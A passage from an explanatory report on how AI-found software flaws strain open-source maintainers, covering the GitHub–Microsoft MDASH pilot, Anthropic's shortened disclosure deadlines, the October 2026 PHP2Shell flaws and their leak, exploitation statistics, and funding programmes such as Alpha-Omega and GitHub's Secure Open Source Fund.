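In the autumn of 2026, GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried the opposite approach, doing nearly all of the checking themselves instead of leaving it to maintainers.

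They used a Microsoft system codenamed MDASH. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes it as more than 100 specialised AI agents, running on several models, that look for flaws, debate one another's findings and try to prove that the flaws are exploitable. In one of Microsoft's tests, it found all 21 flaws that engineers had planted in a private driver, with no false alarms.

In the pilot, MDASH produced thousands of raw findings in six open-source projects. GitHub and Microsoft turned these into 99 private reports (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates from the model's output, and seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then verified each remaining flaw by hand and worked out how to fix it before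 the maintainers heard about it.

This took about two days of manual checking per project. If that means two days of one person's time, each report took roughly an hour, or $100 at the hourly rate used earlier. Doing the same for all 680 projects on Anthropic's list would take one person about six years, a modest expense for a large company. If all seven researchers spent two days on every project, the cost would be seven times as high.

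By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, or 56%, against 12% for Glasswing. They did this despite the six projects receiving about 16 reports each, more than twice Glasswing's average of 7.5. The checking and the suggested fixes probably explain much of the difference. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that reading and understanding an ordinary security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could begin, and that reports with a verified suggestion were much quicker to deal with.

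The choice of projects must matter too. All six, including the web framework Express and the Java networking library Netty, came from a GitHub fund that supports open-source security, so each had maintainers active enough to take part. Other searches of well-staffed software have done about as well. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes bugs that Microsoft's researchers reported using MDASH. Kernel developers had accepted fixes for 38 of the 59 (64%) by the time of the paper.

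Even in the pilot, work piled up after flaws were found. Only 14 of the 55 fixes had reached an official release by mid-November. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time.

### Small projects in the ledger

None of this establishes whether small projects fix fewer of their flaws. The ledger doesn't record a project's size or number of maintainers. A researcher could look those up, but for most unfixed flaws the project's name is still sealed. The public names belong mostly to projects whose maintainers have already responded, so a calculation based on them would overstate how often projects of any size fix their flaws.

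The published findings give some idea of where the attention went. On 2 November the dashboard listed 95 public CVE entries in 42 projects. wolfSSL, FreeRDP, LibreOffice and Wireshark account for nearly half of the entries. A company sells support for wolfSSL, an encryption library with 13 entries, and one of the library's flaws would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. Smaller libraries also appear, such as libass, which draws subtitles, and junrar, which unpacks RAR archives. But somebody at Anthropic thought these projects worth scanning, and the 680 projects that have received reports are equal to about 0.02% of the number of packages on npm alone.

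Anthropic's May update comes closest to comparing results by staffing. Companies that used its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, while maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. That is plausible, but the companies had also chosen to look for flaws, and Anthropic didn't publish how many they left unpatched.

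In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the 90-day disclosure window would shrink to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for all others. The new limits apply to reports from 1 January 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributes the change to the growing chance that others will find the same flaws.

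*AI找漏洞太快* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, sets out the other terms. Anthropic will turn to an outside coordinator if maintainers don't reply within 15 days, down from 30. It will publish full details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. It will negotiate longer deadlines for flaws in critical infrastructure and for those that require a change to a technical standard. The existing seven-day limit for flaws already under attack will stay.

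A volunteer with five spare hours a week has about 21 hours in 30 days. At four hours of triage per report, she can triage five reports, with almost no time left to write a fix. Under the old window she could triage about 16. Anthropic is also putting $35 million in model credits toward organisations that help maintainers, which may help them write patches faster. If a package is abandoned, the shorter deadline only lets attackers read the report sooner.

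Anthropic has so far held back some high and critical flaws whose 90-day deadlines have passed. It is giving their maintainers another 30 days, and from 1 January, under its new rules, it will publish any that remain unfixed. The projects' names will also become public, so researchers will be able to match the flaws against commit histories and compare fix rates between one-person and staffed projects.

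## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and what attackers choose to exploit

A flaw in a maintainer's backlog does no harm until an attacker exploits it. In October 2026 many people expected attackers to exploit PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, on an enormous scale, because AI-assisted audits had found two critical flaws in it.

### Two years from the first sign to a fix

PHP is a programming language used on web servers to build the pages that visitors see. Wikipedia and every WordPress site use it. The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, are memory errors in the parts of PHP that manage memory and handle errors, which nearly every request to a PHP site uses. Under the right conditions, either flaw lets a stranger run code on the server without logging in.

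The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the first flaw to 2024, when the security company Quarkslab did PHP's first outside audit in years. While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a developer noticed signs of a deeper problem. PHP's security team suspected an attack was possible, but nobody could find one, and other flaws looked more urgent.

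The team worked on several possible repairs, but each could break existing websites, give attackers a new way to crash servers, or require changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The team needed consensus to choose a repair and couldn't reach it. Few developers understood that part of the code, and they had other duties, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays people to work on PHP, calls the delay "a structural failure". The team is now moving to majority decisions.

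AI-assisted research ended the argument by showing that the flaw was dangerous. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, and on 11 August it reported an attack that relied on the flaw from 2024. OpenAI reported the same flaw that day, and the cloud security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on 24 August. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Calif built its working attacks with some help from AI.

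Three groups found the same flaw within two weeks. They weren't fully independent, since Calif was working under OpenAI's programme, but it was reasonable to fear that attackers would find it too.

The repair then became the top priority, and several people worked on it full time, eventually at weekends and around the clock. It still took ten weeks, more than twice the 30 days that from January Anthropic will normally allow for a critical flaw.

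### The leak

The Foundation planned to release the fixes on 22 October. The project had given the patch in advance to companies that distribute PHP so that their customers could update at once. As a result, many people outside the project already knew about the flaws.

The flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, relayed PHP's announcement that the release would come at 14:00 UTC the next day, or earlier if details leaked or attacks began.

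Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describes a disorderly night after Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. Copies kept circulating after the original was gone, and strangers began posting attack code, though the PHP Foundation saw none that worked. The Foundation couldn't release the fix immediately because people were still preparing installable packages. One of them was a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

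Early on 21 October Chainguard, one of the distributors, published the repaired software before the embargo ended. The Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks had justified the early release. Barnes (2026) disputes this in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Amazon recorded attempted attacks that night but couldn't tell whether any would have worked. The early release gave Chainguard's customers a few hours of protection, but it also gave attackers a much better clue than the rumours had.

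PHP released the fixes at 13:40 UTC. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that limited access. As with Log4Shell, many organisations didn't know what they were running. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the new package and how to confirm they had it.

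Web hosting companies can update many customers at once, and one, DreamHost, soon reported that it had patched its whole network. But Cisco's research group Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. A VirusTotal analysis that Greig cites found PHP on 5.1 million internet addresses, and at least 758,000 of them (15%) showed versions so old that PHP's developers no longer fix them.

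### What attackers did with the flaws

Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected the security companies' findings as they appeared. One of Amazon's decoy servers, which exist only to record attacks, recorded an attempt on 17 October, three days before the leak. Amazon doesn't know how that attacker learned of the flaw. More attempts, apparently by several attackers, followed between 02:00 and 08:00 UTC on the day of the release. Other security companies also saw attempts before the fixes came out, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026).

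The next day, the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.) Japanese banks had still gone offline.

The first confirmed successful attack was on a decoy server. Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity, published evidence dated 24 October that somebody had run code on one of his decoys. In a later post, Wiz said it had still seen only a limited number of attempts. It knew of no public exploit that worked against arbitrary servers, though partners had privately shown it exploits that worked on a variety of targets.

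The most serious report came from the security company Dream. On 25 October its researchers found traces of a campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment connected to the US government. The attackers appeared to be Chinese and to have used AI, and they combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw in the servers' operating system. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) ran under a headline describing the combined attack as ravaging servers, but 25 seems to be the only published count of victims. By 3 December Irei was asking whether the industry had overreacted.

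Whittaker judged on 30 October that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". Fast patching and the shutdowns may have averted it, or the flaws may have been hard to use. The servers that nobody updated suggest the second explanation. The flaws are more than a decade old, so most of the 758,000 addresses with outdated versions probably have them. If patching had been the main protection, attackers should have broken into those servers in large numbers, and nobody has reported that. Steve Bagley, a computer scientist, has explained that the attack works on dedicated test machines but seldom on busy real ones. Someone may still build a more reliable attack, and intruders who want to stay unnoticed may have taken over more than 25 servers.

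Two days after the release, another PHP flaw became public with no fix available. The Foundation decided against a second emergency release because an attack would need "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*). It left the fix for the routine release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*), which came on 19 November, almost four weeks after the flaw became public. That release repaired seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

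### Fifteen paid people, most of them part-time

The PHP Foundation's executive director, Elizabeth Barron, told Reuters that she was its only full-time member of staff and that 14 contractors, most of them part-time, did the rest of the work. EconoTimes' *PHP Proposals Nearly Double as Contributor Growth Falls Behind* (2026) reports these figures and adds that people were proposing nearly twice as many code changes as a year earlier, with no matching growth in contributors. Barron called the Foundation "under-funded", according to the headline of Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026).

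Companies, a public fund and individual donors pay for the PHP Foundation's work. The PHP Foundation (2025) lists its largest sponsors as the software company JetBrains, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency and Automattic, which runs WordPress.com. Laravel, which makes a popular PHP toolkit, and the hosting company GoDaddy rank below them. The PHP Foundation (2026) counted 536 sponsors and individual contributors in 2025, and its developers wrote about 42% of the changes to PHP's core that year.

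The other 58% came from people the Foundation doesn't pay. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, exaggerates by saying that PHP depends on a few volunteers working in their free time. PHP counts as well staffed, with more paid people than curl, but its two-year delay shows that few of them could repair the part that needed fixing.

The PHP security team also had a backlog of reports. A week before the emergency, Daubois (2026) wrote in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that since 1 July the team had published 15 CVEs and closed 106 other reports as harmless, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. That is about eight reports a week, of which one in eight led to a CVE. If each took four hours, reviewing them would take 32 hours a week, before any fixes. Daubois says that ruling out a nonexistent crash reported in unchecked model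 output takes as long as confirming a real bug.

The team also uses a restricted OpenAI model to check the claims in reports and identify those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision. Small projects rarely have such access. The Foundation got its access to Claude Mythos mostly through personal connections at a funding organisation.

### How many flaws attackers use

PHP2Shell is a rare case, because attackers never use most flaws. The table compares four counts from late 2026. The French technology site Clubic reported the first in November. The second and fourth come from the journalist Brian Krebs, relayed by Kershaw (2026) in *This Week In Security*. The third is from VulnCheck.

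| Flaws counted | Total | Known exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All CVEs of 2026, by mid-November | over 100,000 | about 1,400 | about 1.4% |
| All CVEs of 2026, by the US government's list of exploited flaws | about 95,000 | about 200 | 0.2% |
| CVEs that credit Anthropic, by 9 November | 442 | 2 | 0.45% |
| Microsoft's November fixes | nearly 1,100 | 1 | 0.1% |

The 1,400 is 1.4% of 100,000. The government's list is stricter and much shorter. Microsoft's count covers only attacks known on the day of the fix, so it will probably rise.

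Attackers have exploited two of the 442 flaws Anthropic found. If they had exploited these flaws as often as others, the expected number would be about six, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be only about one in twenty. Many of the flaws are recent, though, and attackers may not have got to them yet. VulnCheck takes the low number as evidence against Anthropic's warnings about how dangerous its model's discoveries could be. But maintainers usually publish a CVE along with a fix, so the low number may also mean that reporting the flaws worked.

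The catalogue has more than doubled in a year, but according to Clubic the exploited share has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from roughly 700 to 1,400. If AI were finding mainly trivial flaws, the share should have fallen. The sceptics still have a good case that mass finding has not yet led to mass exploitation, since nearly all of the extra flaws have gone unused.

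### Popular products and small packages

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of exploited flaws by project size, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In the week Kershaw describes, attackers were targeting flaws in Microsoft Outlook, Google Chrome and OpenSSH. Zlib, a small compression library that a huge amount of software includes, received more than a dozen security fixes that same week, and Kershaw mentions no attacks on those flaws.

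The OpenSSH flaw comes closest to an attack through a dependency. It let strangers into some accounts that should not accept a password, and in practice it mainly affected Alpine Linux, a small system that many developers use as a base for packaging their own software. Someone who runs such a package, called a Docker image, may never have chosen Alpine or noticed that the package included OpenSSH. The finder of the flaw recommended checking "a lot of the docker images you've pulled." The US government put the flaw on its list on 9 November and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

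A rough calculation suggests why attackers prefer widely used software. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of exposed servers and each compromised server earns the attacker $10. If building the attack costs $50,000, the attacker needs 500,000 exposed servers to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, 10,000 are enough. Many more projects become profitable to attack, but a package on 300 servers still doesn't, and an attacker who could target software on five million servers will start with that.

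Transitive dependencies make this calculation harder. A tiny package may be on 10,000 servers inside hundreds of different programs, and the attacker may need a new method for each program because each uses the package differently. Attackers using Log4Shell avoided this problem because programs all log text in much the same way, and PHP2Shell affects code that runs whatever the website does. Most small packages are not used so uniformly. AI could make it easier to adapt an attack to each program, and small packages would then lose part of their protection.

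One government server can be worth more to spies than thousands of ordinary ones, so they would have a reason to exploit an obscure package if the right target ran it. The campaign that Dream found had few victims and may have been espionage.

The records are also biased towards popular software. Much of the evidence of attacks comes from decoy servers, which people set up to look like common targets. Nobody runs a decoy for each of npm's four million packages, so an attack on an obscure one could go unrecorded.

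### From a public hint to an attack

An attacker who hears that an open-source program has a flaw can look for it in the code. A rumour about which feature is involved narrows the search, and the published fix narrows it much more, because the attacker can compare the old and new versions and study only the lines that changed. Experts have worked this way for decades, but it took time, and most hints were too vague to be worth pursuing.

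According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Cambridge computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks, so embargoes protect users less than they used to and projects need to patch and release faster.

The PHP leak partly supports his view. Amazon saw a burst of attempts about eleven hours after the CVE numbers began circulating and more than eleven hours before the fix. The first confirmed success came three days after the fix. AI seems to have shortened the time to a first attempt more clearly than the time to a working attack, at least for a flaw this difficult.

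Some projects are already releasing faster. OpenSSH's developers have several times seen a researcher independently find a security bug that AI tools had already found. Kershaw reports that the developers will now publish fixes more often instead of saving them up. That takes more of the maintainers' time, because each release needs testing and announcing.

A public fix can also reveal a flaw that nobody is discussing. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security describes what he calls backport gaps in Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, a podcast interview. Developers usually repair a flaw first in the code for the next version. They then have to backport the repair, which means copying it into the version people are using. If they forget, anyone can read the fix but users don't have it.

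Nisimi found that developers in these cases usually knew they were fixing a security flaw, and that the note on the change often cited the security advisory. A program can therefore search for such notes and check whether the released version includes the change. He says his own automated search has returned thousands of results. He hasn't said how many are serious, and Orca sells security tools, but the gaps he describes include severe flaws in well-known projects.

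He blames manual work. Only the maintainers know which old versions they still support, and automating the copying takes skills that many of them lack. He says projects with few maintainers tend to spend their time on features, and some set up automation they never use. But his examples come from popular projects, so they don't show that small ones have more gaps.

Most fixes from the GitHub and Microsoft pilot had not reached an official release by mid-November, which left similar gaps. The curl team now deliberately accepts such gaps for less serious flaws.

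### Who waits longest

Some users can protect themselves without waiting for an official release. A large company can apply the fix to its own copy, and Linux distributions often do the same for their users. But someone who installs a package from npm or PyPI normally gets only what the maintainer publishes. When libxslt had no active maintainer, its users waited more than four months for the official fix to a public flaw.

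An abandoned package may never get a fixed release. If a stranger posts a patch that nobody can release, it helps attackers immediately but helps users only if they find it and apply it themselves. Replacing the package is often safest, but few projects in the npm study ever removed their abandoned packages.

Users may not even get a warning. PHP has issued its own CVE numbers since 2019, but many small projects rely on GitHub for theirs, and Daubois writes that GitHub's reviews now take weeks for some reports. The scanners that companies use to check their dependencies will usually miss a flaw until it has an entry.

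Like users of abandoned packages, the owners of the 758,000 addresses with outdated PHP will never get a fix for the versions they run. But they were at least warned in October to upgrade, and newer versions exist. People who use an abandoned package deep inside somebody else's program are unlikely to hear of its flaw, and for now they are safe mainly because attackers have easier targets.

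## Alpha-Omega, the Sovereign Tech Agency and other funds: who gets paid

Repairing neglected packages takes time that somebody usually has to pay for. Companies paid for very little of this work before April 2014, when a flaw called Heartbleed became public in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts traffic for much of the web.

### Heartbleed and the first shared fund

A computer can check that an encrypted connection still works by sending a short message, called a heartbeat, which the computer at the other end sends back. The message includes its own length, and OpenSSL didn't check that number. An attacker could send a single byte, claim it was 64,000 bytes long, and receive that byte followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include other people's passwords or the secret key that proved the site's identity. The flaw had been in OpenSSL's releases for two years, and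 about half a million websites were vulnerable. A Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently at about the same time, which fits Simon's objection to Rescorla that different people keep finding the same bugs.

When the Heartbleed bug was disclosed in 2014, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Within three weeks, the Linux Foundation persuaded a dozen large companies, including Google, Microsoft and Facebook, to promise $100,000 a year each for three years to a new Core Infrastructure Initiative. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and also supported OpenSSH. OpenSSF later took over its role.

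By August 2026 OpenSSL was getting roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Checking them at four hours each would take 280 hours a month, far more than one developer works, but OpenSSL can now pay engineers to do it. The companies paid only after a disaster, though, and mostly for the project that had caused it. libxml2 and XZ Utils were also on a huge number of machines and got nothing comparable.

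### What the shared code is worth

Campaigners for more funding often cite *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou that the Linux Foundation sponsored. The paper combines an earlier edition of the Linux Foundation's census with scans of nearly nine million websites to learn which packages companies use (Wladawsky-Berger 2024, *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software*).

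They then counted each package's lines of code, converted the lines into working hours with a standard formula, and multiplied the hours by programmers' wages. Writing all the widely used packages once would cost about $4.15 billion, with a range from $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion. To estimate what the packages are worth to their users, they multiplied each package's cost by the number of companies using it. A package that costs $200,000 to write and has 5,000 corporate users is therefore valued at $1 billion. These values add up to $8.8 trillion, with a range from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. Since companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, the paper concludes that they would spend 3.5 times as much without open source.

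Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that companies wouldn't each write their own copy, because somebody would write the code once and sell it to the rest. The paper estimates this case too, in an appendix, and gets $177 million. Whitacre is right that the $8.8 trillion estimate assumes duplicate work that companies would avoid. But $177 million is less than a twentieth of the cost of writing the code, so it is hard to see how anyone could stay in business selling it.

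Neither figure measures the damage that flaws do, but the $4.15 billion is more useful for judging how much upkeep should cost. Assuming that annual upkeep costs a tenth of the software's original price, the widely used packages need about $415 million a year. The true need is probably higher because the estimate omits operating systems, according to The Decoder's *Study*.

About 3,000 developers, 5% of those in the data, wrote more than 93% of the code by value. Paying each of them for one day a week at $100 an hour would cost about $120 million a year.

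### Alpha-Omega: large grants to established organisations

Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation programme that began in 2022, is the main industry fund for open-source security. By March 2026 it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million. That month, Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage this money together.

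Alpha-Omega spent over $7 million in 2025, according to its *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*. Half paid for security engineers at major open-source foundations, $1.75 million went to package registries, and $1.25 million paid for more than 60 audits, or about $20,000 each. OpenSSF counts $5.8 million for 14 critical projects, an average of roughly $410,000. The recipients were established bodies such as the Apache, Eclipse and Rust foundations, according to Alpha-Omega's *AO Quarterly Report 2025 Q3* (2025).

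Applicants to Alpha-Omega have to explain why their code is critical infrastructure and how they will measure success. The fund now takes applications four times a year and helps promising applicants write their proposals. Its grant agreements contain few deadlines, but recipients publish monthly reports, and further funding depends on progress.

The best-documented result comes from Drupal, a system for building websites, which received a six-month grant in 2026 to deal with AI-found flaws. Farriss's *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* describes a part-time team in which one person writes patches, two members of the existing volunteer security team review them, one protects the servers that distribute Drupal's code, and two coordinate. Drupal doesn't let people approve their own fixes, so one full-time engineer would probably have written fixes faster than the volunteers could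 review them.

The team had promised to resolve eight security issues in six months, and it resolved ten in its first six weeks. It also built tools, including one that sorts about 40,000 old emails to help it recognise duplicate reports. *256 Advisories in Five Months* (2026) reports that Drupal published 256 security advisories from June to October, more than in the previous 30 months combined.

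Nobody can tell how many of the 256 advisories Drupal would have issued without the grant, and not every advisory announces a fix. On 10 June, for example, the security team published an advisory, reproduced by Vulners, that declared an add-on called Mother May I unsupported because its maintainer had left a known flaw unfixed.

Drupal's backlog also seems to have moved to the next stage, releases, as the CNCF post predicted for open source generally. A fix can be ready well before users can install it, because someone still has to prepare, test and package the release (Jason (2026), in *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall*). The grant paid for finding, triage and fixes, but Drupal also needed people to make releases. Money for that work has shrunk while reports have risen. In November Drupal cut security support for each minor version to eight months,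 which gives users about two months to move after the next version appears (Abbas (2026), in *Drupal Cuts Minor-Release Security Support to Eight Months Amid Funding Strain*).

### The Sovereign Tech Agency: public money for specific work

Germany's government set up the Sovereign Tech Agency in 2022, originally as the Sovereign Tech Fund, to pay for the upkeep of software that other software depends on. By the end of 2024 it had put about €24 million into some 60 projects, or around €400,000 each, mostly through contracts for agreed pieces of work. It considers how widely used a project is and whether it has too few maintainers. Rankings such as the OpenSSF criticality score work against understaffed projects because they give more active projects higher scores.

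The agency's contracts are still large, and somebody has to apply for and manage them. GNOME received €1 million for work that included improving accessibility and security on the Linux desktop. libxml2, which GNOME hosts, had received only about $11,000 in donations.

The agency also paid for the 2024 audit that led to the first signs of one of the PHP2Shell flaws, but the audit money couldn't speed up the repair, which took two years.

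### GitHub's fund: $10,000 and a course

GitHub launched its Secure Open Source Fund in late 2024 with $1.25 million for 125 projects. Its backers include Microsoft, American Express, Shopify and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. By August 2026 it had supported 188 projects and 290 maintainers, according to Plushcap's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*.

Each project in the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund gets $10,000. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, $6,000 comes during a three-week course and $2,000 at each of two security checks, six and twelve months later. The course includes secure coding, planning for likely attacks, and handling vulnerability reports. *Strengthening Security with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund* (2026), from the electric car charging software project evcc, describes about 20 live video sessions with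 homework in between. At $100 an hour, the grant pays for 100 hours, and the course takes up a good part of them.

GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* reports that, over the first three courses, 138 projects published 191 new CVEs and dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys. Nearly all the projects in the third course finished it with GitHub's main security features switched on. GitHub hasn't published a comparison with similar projects outside the fund, so some of this work might have happened anyway.

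The training may also have helped the six projects in the MDASH pilot, all from this fund, fix as many flaws as they did. But GitHub selected these projects for the fund and again for the pilot, presumably because their maintainers were responsive.

### Credits are not cash

AI companies give much more in credits for using their models than in cash. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a Defender Advantage Fund of $35 million in credits. The company had donated $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations through Project Glasswing. GitHub's ratio is similar. According to its *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, projects in its fourth course received $10,000 in cash and $100,000 in credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

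A maintainer can't pay rent with credits, and they can add to her work if she spends them searching for vulnerabilities. At the $5.56 per report that Maaz and colleagues paid in their trial on Python packages, $10,000 of credits would buy about 1,800 reports. Triaging them at four hours each would take 7,200 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. The same credits could save her time if she spent them on removing duplicates, reproducing crashes or drafting patches.

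Anthropic has aimed its fund at the second kind of use. The credits go to organisations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy, or try to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) calls the industry's financial commitments "a genuine start" but argues that AI companies should give maintainers direct support and publish more data from their searches. It expects programmes to fail if they find flaws without considering whether projects can respond.

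The table is a rough comparison of one year's cash and credits. It treats the $12.5 million as one year's funding, though the money may have to last longer, and uses the Sovereign Tech Agency's average annual spending up to 2024.

| Funder | Cash | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | $12.5 million | some access to AI tools |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | about $12 million | – |
| GitHub fund, third and fourth courses | $1.2 million | up to $5 million |
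| Anthropic, announced in 2026 | $4 million | $35 million |
| **Total** | **about $30 million** | **about $40 million** |

Some of Anthropic's $4 million may also be part of the $12.5 million. The table leaves out up to $100 million in free usage that Anthropic promised for Glasswing, because much of that was for companies searching their own software.

### How far the cash would go

A maintainer who works one day a week at $100 an hour costs about $40,000 a year. The table shows the cost of paying one such maintainer for every project in each of four groups.

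| Group | Projects | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November 2026 | 680 | $27 million |
| Popular npm packages that Miller and colleagues found abandoned | 4,108 | $164 million |
| Critical projects that Alpha-Omega hopes to help | 10,000 | $400 million |
| All npm packages | about 4 million | $160 billion |

All the current funding would pay for one day of work a week at each of roughly the projects already on Anthropic's list, with nothing left for registries, audits or anyone else. Paying for 10,000 projects would take about thirteen times as much. That would still be only about $1 for every $8,500 that companies using the software spent on software in 2020. It is also close to the $415 million estimate based on a tenth of the cost of rewriting the software, though both estimates rest on round numbers.

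Alpha-Omega plans to give the 10,000 projects tools, access to AI models and training, and it also hopes to teach 100,000 maintainers to use AI on their own code. It can't be planning to pay each project, since $12.5 million divided among them would be $1,250 each, enough to triage three reports at four hours per report.

The totals exclude the salaries of employees who work on open source for their companies, which are a much larger contribution. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports that in a Linux Foundation survey of 567 organisations, 72% said they contributed in some way and 47% sent in bug fixes. But companies mostly assign staff to software they know they use, so this help is least likely to reach a small package deep in a dependency tree.

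### Who is left out

The funds all favour projects that somebody has noticed and that have people to accept the money. None simply works down a ranking of critical projects. Applicants to Alpha-Omega must argue for their own importance. GitHub approached evcc and invited the AI assistant OpenClaw because OpenClaw was the fastest-growing open-source project on the site. Twelve of the 50 projects in the fourth course were AI or machine-learning software.

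GitHub's fund does accept some small, thinly maintained packages. Its fourth course included core-js, which dom-typer installs indirectly, and termcolor, which colours text in a terminal. The third included rimraf, which deletes folders. Most people who have these packages never chose them, so the fund reaches beyond famous names. But each package had a maintainer who could spend three weeks on a course.

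Money for a registry helps many more packages than money for a single project. Alpha-Omega paid for the first full outside security audit of Hex, the package registry for the Erlang and Elixir languages, which it says has had 15 billion downloads. Registries can also make it harder to publish a package with a stolen password, which protects abandoned packages as well as popular ones. This wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who had permission to publish, and it doesn't fix flaws in the packages' code.

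Large foundations also attract money more easily than small ones. Zorz compares the Linux Foundation's 2024 income of $292 million with the $2.4 million received by the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts log4j. Apache has since started a $10 million AI initiative with a first donation of $1.75 million, nearly three quarters of the foundation's 2024 income.

### Reaching the packages nobody funds

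A shared triage team can help packages that could never apply for a grant. Drupal's team is the closest existing example, because its patch writer works on volunteers' add-ons as well as the main system. The team also wants to check reports as they arrive and, before a person reads them, return any that lack enough context or steps to reproduce the flaw. Drupal's maintainers asked the team to limit AI to one triage task per issue and to keep bots from commenting on every change.

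Rust, a programming language with its own package registry, has a smaller version. The Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* introduces Jacob Finkelman, whom the foundation is paying for six months with Alpha-Omega money. He checks whether reported flaws, including those from Project Glasswing, are real before maintainers see them, and he helps write fixes. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, enough to triage 250 reports at four hours each. He is focusing on the packages that Rust programmers use most, and the foundation especially wants to hear from maintainers with time to collaborate. Both choices make sense for one person on a short contract, but they leave out less-used packages whose maintainers have little time.

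Verified patches save time too, as the MDASH pilot suggests, but only if somebody can accept and publish them. For an abandoned package, a shared maintainer could do that. Debian has for years had a shared group look after packages that volunteers give up, until somebody adopts them or Debian drops them. If an abandoned npm package needs ten hours of work a year, enough to triage a report and release a simple fix, the 4,108 abandoned packages would need about 41,000 hours a year, or around twenty full-time people, at a cost of $4.1 million. Paying a separate part-time maintainer for each package would cost forty times as much.

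The estimate depends on the flaws being simple, and the first year would cost more if AI searches turned up a backlog. Shared maintainers would need the right to publish new releases of the packages. PyPI's rules let a new owner take over an abandoned project name if the old owner can't be reached and certain other conditions are met. The XZ Utils backdoor, added by a stranger who had become a maintainer, shows why registries should be careful with such transfers, but a known organisation with named employees is a much safer successor than an unknown volunteer.

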